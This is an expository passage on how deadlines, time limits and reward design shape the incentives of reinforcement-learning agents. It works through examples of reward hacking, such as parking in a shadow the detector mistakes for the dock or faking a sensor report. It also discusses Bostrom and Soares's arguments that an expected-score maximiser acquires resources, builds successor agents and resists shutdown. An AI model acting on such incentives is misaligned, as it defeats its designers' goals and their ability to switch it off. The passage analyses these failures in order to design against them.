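Detector errors that occur in a fixed location are worse, because an agent can learn to exploit them. If a patch of shadow always looks like the dock and is closer than the real one, an agent that maximises its reward will learn to park in the shadow. A success rate calculated from the same detector would be 100 per cent, so testing the robot requires a second source of labels that was not used in training.

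## How a bound changes what the agent is motivated to do

A deadline breaks ties between policies, but it also becomes part of the goal and can change the agent's behaviour well before it expires.

### The last step before the deadline

Suppose the robot's goal is F≤k *dock*, a closed door has delayed it, and it has one move left. A corridor leads safely to the dock in three moves. The robot can also drop down a shaft, which puts it on the dock in one move with probability 0.05 and otherwise destroys it. The corridor gives it no chance of docking in time, so the best policy is to drop. With three or more moves left, the robot could have taken the corridor and docked in time with probability 1. The countdown construction sends a late robot and a destroyed robot to the same *rejecting* state, so both outcomes get the same reward.

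Adding "and stay intact" to the formula does not make the robot choose the corridor. A late robot violates the combined formula even if it stays intact, so the drop still scores 0.05 and the corridor 0. If the robot instead earns two separate rewards, 1 for docking in time and w for being intact 100 steps later, the drop is worth 0.05 + 0.05w and the corridor is worth w. The robot then takes the corridor if w is above about 0.053.

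*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) warns that agents may take more risks as a time limit approaches. In one example, a car is stuck in a queue nine places from its exit. At each step it can stay in the queue, which moves it forward with probability 0.5, or overtake, which moves it forward with probability 0.8 but causes a crash with probability 0.1. If the car is one place from the exit with one step left, overtaking succeeds with probability 0.8 and staying with probability 0.5. With two steps left, the car should stay in the queue first, which gives it a 0.9 chance overall, against 0.88 if it overtakes first. An agent that could observe the remaining time learned to adjust its risk-taking to the time left.

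Such a gamble can be right. If the car carries medicine that spoils at noon, arriving at one o'clock may be no better for the patient than never arriving. The gamble is a mistake only when the designer added the deadline for some other reason, such as making the goal learnable.

### The first step after the deadline

A robot near an open stairwell has met the goal G≤100 *safe* once it has stayed safe for 100 moves. After that, every action is equally good under the goal, including driving into the stairwell. The robot remains in an absorbing state only in the product MDP, and the real robot can still fall.

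This indifference also affects earlier choices. Suppose the robot has five steps left and can take one of two routes. The first has a 0.1 per cent risk of a fall at each step. The second is safe for five steps, but the robot cannot turn back and will fall off a ledge at the sixth. The first route scores 0.995 and the second scores 1, so the robot takes the second.

Pardo and colleagues observed something similar in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns rewards for moving forward. When episodes lasted 300 steps, an agent that could observe the remaining time learned to throw itself forward at the end, which they call a "photo finish". This gains some distance, but the robot would fall if the simulation continued.

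A designer can prevent this by adding a condition on the final state, such as requiring the robot to be parked at its charger at step 100. The route to the ledge then scores 0. But the designer has to know of a place where the robot will remain safe after the deadline.

### When the learner cannot see the clock

If an agent doesn't observe how many steps are left, situations that call for different actions look the same to it. In the smallest example from Pardo and colleagues, an agent can stay where it is or jump into a trap. The jump gives a reward of 1, and every later step in the trap gives a reward of −1. The agent should jump at the last step, but it can't tell which step that is if it doesn't observe how many are left.

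A learner can also mistake the end of a training episode for a failure. Suppose the robot earns 1 for every safe step, with γ = 0.99, and stands in a spot with no danger at all. The true value of this spot is 100. Training episodes last 100 steps. In 99 of every 100 updates, the learner adds the discounted value of the next state to the reward, but at the time limit it adds nothing, as though the robot had fallen. If the robot always stands still, the estimate V therefore settles where

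V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99V,

which is about 50. The learner has in effect assigned a 1 per cent risk of death per step to standing still. As Pardo and colleagues point out, this apparent risk depends on the agent's own behaviour. A spot that the robot always leaves before the episode ends appears to carry no such risk.

If the time limit is part of the task, the agent needs the remaining time as an input. Pardo and colleagues tested this on 19 simulated control tasks with the learning algorithm PPO. The input clearly improved performance on several of them, especially without discounting, where agents that lacked it often did drastically worse. If the limit only serves to restart training, then when an episode reaches it, the learner should use its own estimate of the last state's value instead of 0. A Hopper agent trained this way, in episodes of no more than 300 steps, could hop for at least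 a million steps, or about two hours.

They also compared the variants, which differed only in how they treated the time limit, on a small grid. One goal gave a reward of 50, another gave 20, each move gave -1, and an episode lasted three steps. The uncorrected learner always headed for the nearest goal, even when it could not arrive in time. The agent that knew the remaining time headed for the nearest goal only when it could reach it before time ran out, and otherwise stayed put. The agent that treated the limit as a mere interruption headed for the more valuable goal, however far away it was.

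### When failure costs less than success

Designers often give an agent a reward of −1 for each step to make it hurry. Suppose a robot's goal is 20 steps away, a stairwell is two steps away, and the step penalties stop once the robot falls. Walking to the goal then earns −20 in total and falling earns −2, so the robot gets more reward by falling down the stairs. An added penalty above 18 for falling would prevent this here, but a goal 200 steps away would need a penalty above 198. If the robot instead receives 1 on acceptance and 0 otherwise, walking to the goal earns 1 and falling earns 0 at any distance.

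*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) found this kind of bias in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. The agent's reward comes from a classifier trained to tell the agent's moves from the expert's. After an episode ends, every later reward is implicitly 0, so the agent benefits from ending the episode early if the classifier's rewards are always negative, and from prolonging it if they are always positive.

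In their example, an expert goes from s₁ to s₂ and then to the goal. The moves earn about 0.30 and 0.48, and going back from s₂ to s₁ earns about 0. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a discounted total of 0.77, but an agent that goes back once before finishing gets 1.06 because it earns the reward for the first move twice.

Kostrikov and colleagues correct the bias by also learning a reward for the absorbing state. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) objects that an episode can end in several ways, only some of which complete the task. All of these endings lead to the same absorbing state, so its reward is the same whether the agent completes the task or falls. The constructions for temporal formulas avoid this problem because they have separate accepting and rejecting states.

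A reward on acceptance alone gives the agent no reason to finish early. With a deadline of k steps, a designer can add a small penalty κ per step. The penalties total at most kκ, so the policy that maximises the new total reward has a satisfaction probability within kκ of the best. For a deadline of 100 steps, a penalty of 0.0001 per step lowers the satisfaction probability by at most 0.01 in any environment. The total penalty has no such limit when the goal is unbounded.

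### Moving windows and random deadlines

One way to avoid a last step is to keep moving the deadline. With a *receding horizon*, the agent plans at every step as though it had H steps left, carries out the first action and plans again. A robot three steps from the dock will then take the corridor if H is at least 3, but will drop down the shaft immediately if H is 2. H also has to be large enough for the agent to detect dangers while it can still avoid them. If a one-way road ends at a cliff after 150 steps, a robot with an H of 100 may enter the road and discover the cliff when it can no longer turn back.

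For "eventually" goals, a moving window can bring back endless postponement. Suppose a robot's battery would fail on the way to the dock with probability 0.5, and each step of charging halves this probability. The trip takes one step. With a 20-step window, the best plan is to charge for 19 steps and then go. One step later, the window again covers 20 steps, so the best plan is again to charge for 19 steps and then go. The robot never leaves, even though each plan ends with the trip to the dock.

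The random deadlines of Littman and colleagues handle this case properly. At c = 0.99, another step of charging is worth the delay only if the battery's failure probability is above about 0.02, so the robot charges for five steps and then goes.

Random deadlines also change when the robot gambles on the shaft. If the clock is first tested after the first move, the three-step corridor succeeds with probability 0.98 at c = 0.99, so the robot walks. But if the corridor is 300 steps long, the probability is just below 0.05, and the robot drops down the shaft on its first move. The robot now becomes more reckless as the distance grows, rather than as time passes.

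For G_c *safe*, the robot has a reason to avoid falls at every step, provided that the clock exists only in the calculation, but it discounts late falls heavily. Suppose it can choose between the inner patrol route, where it falls after 1,000 steps on average, and a road where it is certain to fall at step 240. At c = 0.99, the robot prefers the road, which scores 1 − 0.99²⁴⁰, or 0.9104, while the patrol route scores 0.9099.

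### Raising the probability without end

The dock example assumes that the robot knows when it has docked. Without that knowledge, an agent may have reason to keep acting even if its goal seems to have a clear end. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on the risks of very capable AI, considers a system with the goal of making exactly one million paperclips. After making them, the system still can't be certain that it has succeeded, because it may have miscounted. Counting again raises its expected score a little, so a system that maximises its expected score keeps counting and may acquire ever more resources to do so.

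Nate Soares, then the executive director of MIRI, made the same argument in a 2017 talk, *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. His example is the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which has to fill a cauldron. The broom's score is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, so adding water to a full cauldron does not raise the score. But if the broom is 99.9 per cent sure that the cauldron is full, because there might be a leak, for instance, it can still raise its expected score by using spare resources to increase that probability. Soares concludes that maximising an expected score makes even a bounded goal open-ended.

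Suppose each inspection finds and repairs nine in ten of the remaining faults. The probability of success rises from 99.9 to 99.99 to 99.999 per cent, so another inspection is always better than stopping. With a penalty of 0.0001 per step, the broom would stop after one inspection, because the first adds 0.0009 to the probability and the second only 0.00009. But the penalty depends only on time, so it is the same whether the broom spends a step seizing another workshop or standing still.

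Eliezer Yudkowsky's talk *AI Alignment* considers a penalty on the agent's total effect on the world. Such a penalty is hard to define well. An agent that has to cure a patient's cancer could reduce its measured effect by making sure the patient dies anyway. In a chaotic system such as the weather, any action changes almost everything, so the penalty may not discourage large interventions.

One could also base the reward on a sensor's report that the cauldron is full. The agent can then be certain of its reward and has no reason to keep inspecting the cauldron. However, it has a reason to produce the report in whatever way is easiest, just as the robot parks in a shadow that its detector mistakes for the dock.

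How far the argument applies to a system depends on how the system chooses its actions. An agent that learns by trial and error will see about one failure in 1,000 episodes with a policy that succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, and usually none with one that succeeds 99.99 per cent of the time. This difference gives it little reason to learn to check endlessly. Soares describes an agent that plans with an explicit model, which can compute the difference directly.

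### What a deadline can end

If the broom has to fill the cauldron by noon, the goal gives it no reason to act after noon. It may still be unsure whether it succeeded, but adding more water can't change whether the cauldron was full in time. This indifference after the deadline is an advantage here, whereas under G≤100 *safe* it is dangerous because the goal gives the agent no reason to stay safe from step 101 onward.

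A random deadline does not have this effect. At step 1,000, the benefit of another inspection is scaled down by the chance that the clock is still running, but it remains positive, so inspecting is still better than stopping unless it has some downside. The same is true of an instruction to finish "as soon as possible", since an agent that has apparently finished can still check whether it really has.

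Until noon, the fixed deadline leaves the agent's motive to raise its probability of success intact and adds a reason to hurry. The broom may have reason to get more brooms immediately. Soares also points out that switching the system off would lower its probability of success, which gives it a reason to prevent shutdown. A deadline doesn't remove that reason while time remains.

The agent must also know that the deadline has passed. If it assigns a one-in-a-million probability to its clock being fast, adding more water may still help. Bostrom's argument about the paperclips therefore applies to time as well. A recurring goal, such as making a million paperclips every year, has no final deadline. Resources gathered this year could raise the system's chances in every later year. Seizing them might also provoke resistance and endanger next year's target, but that risk restrains only a system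 that could lose the conflict.

A designer can also stop the program itself after k steps, which is different from putting a deadline in the goal. If the program stops but the goal has no deadline, the agent has a reason to leave something behind that will continue its work. In Yudkowsky's version of the cauldron story, the agent builds other agents in case something happens to it. If the goal expires but the program keeps running, an indifferent agent still controls a robot. Using the same deadline for the program and the goal avoids both problems, although machines that the agent started earlier may continue to run.

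### Aiming for a set level

Soares calls the open problem of making a system that does not try too hard "mild optimization". One proposal is to give the agent a target level, or *aspiration*, instead of a maximum. The agent then tries to make the expected score equal to the target. Requiring a probability of at least 95 per cent would not be enough, because a policy that maximises the probability also meets that requirement.

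Suppose the robot has two steps left. At each step it can wait or try the quick docking manoeuvre, which succeeds with probability 0.5. Its chance of docking can be anything from 0, if it waits twice, to 0.75, if it tries twice. The target is 0.6.

1. If it tries now, its overall chance will be between 0.5 and 0.75, depending on what it does after a failure. The target is 40 per cent of the way up this range.
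2. If the attempt fails, the achievable range becomes 0 to 0.5. The robot's new target is 40 per cent of the way up that range, or 0.2.
3. It therefore makes the second attempt with probability 0.4 and otherwise waits.

The total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6, as required. When no single action has the target within its range, the agent chooses at random between one action that would fall short of the target and one that would exceed it. In a finite environment without loops, this method always meets an achievable target exactly if the agent's model is correct.

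An agent can meet its target and still behave in extreme ways. Suppose a system does everything it can to succeed 95 per cent of the time and ensures failure the rest of the time. Its success probability is about 0.95, but it is an extreme maximiser 95 per cent of the time. Similarly, a system scored on the Earth's average temperature could meet its target by choosing at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The designer therefore also needs a way to choose moderate actions from the many that meet the target, which raises the problem of measuring side effects again.

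An agent given an exact target, such as a success probability of 0.95, may pursue it too hard by spending resources to get closer to it. Accepting any value between, say, 0.9 and 0.99 reduces this incentive and leaves the agent more freedom to choose harmless actions.

If a safety goal's target level is below the maximum, the robot must, perversely, sometimes fail when it could have stayed safe. For example, a robot that could satisfy G≤100 *safe* with probability 0.95 but has a target of 0.9 must sometimes fall when it could have avoided falling. A target level therefore suits the errand better than the safety condition. A designer could require the robot to keep its risk of falling as low as possible and apply the target only to its chance of completing the errand.
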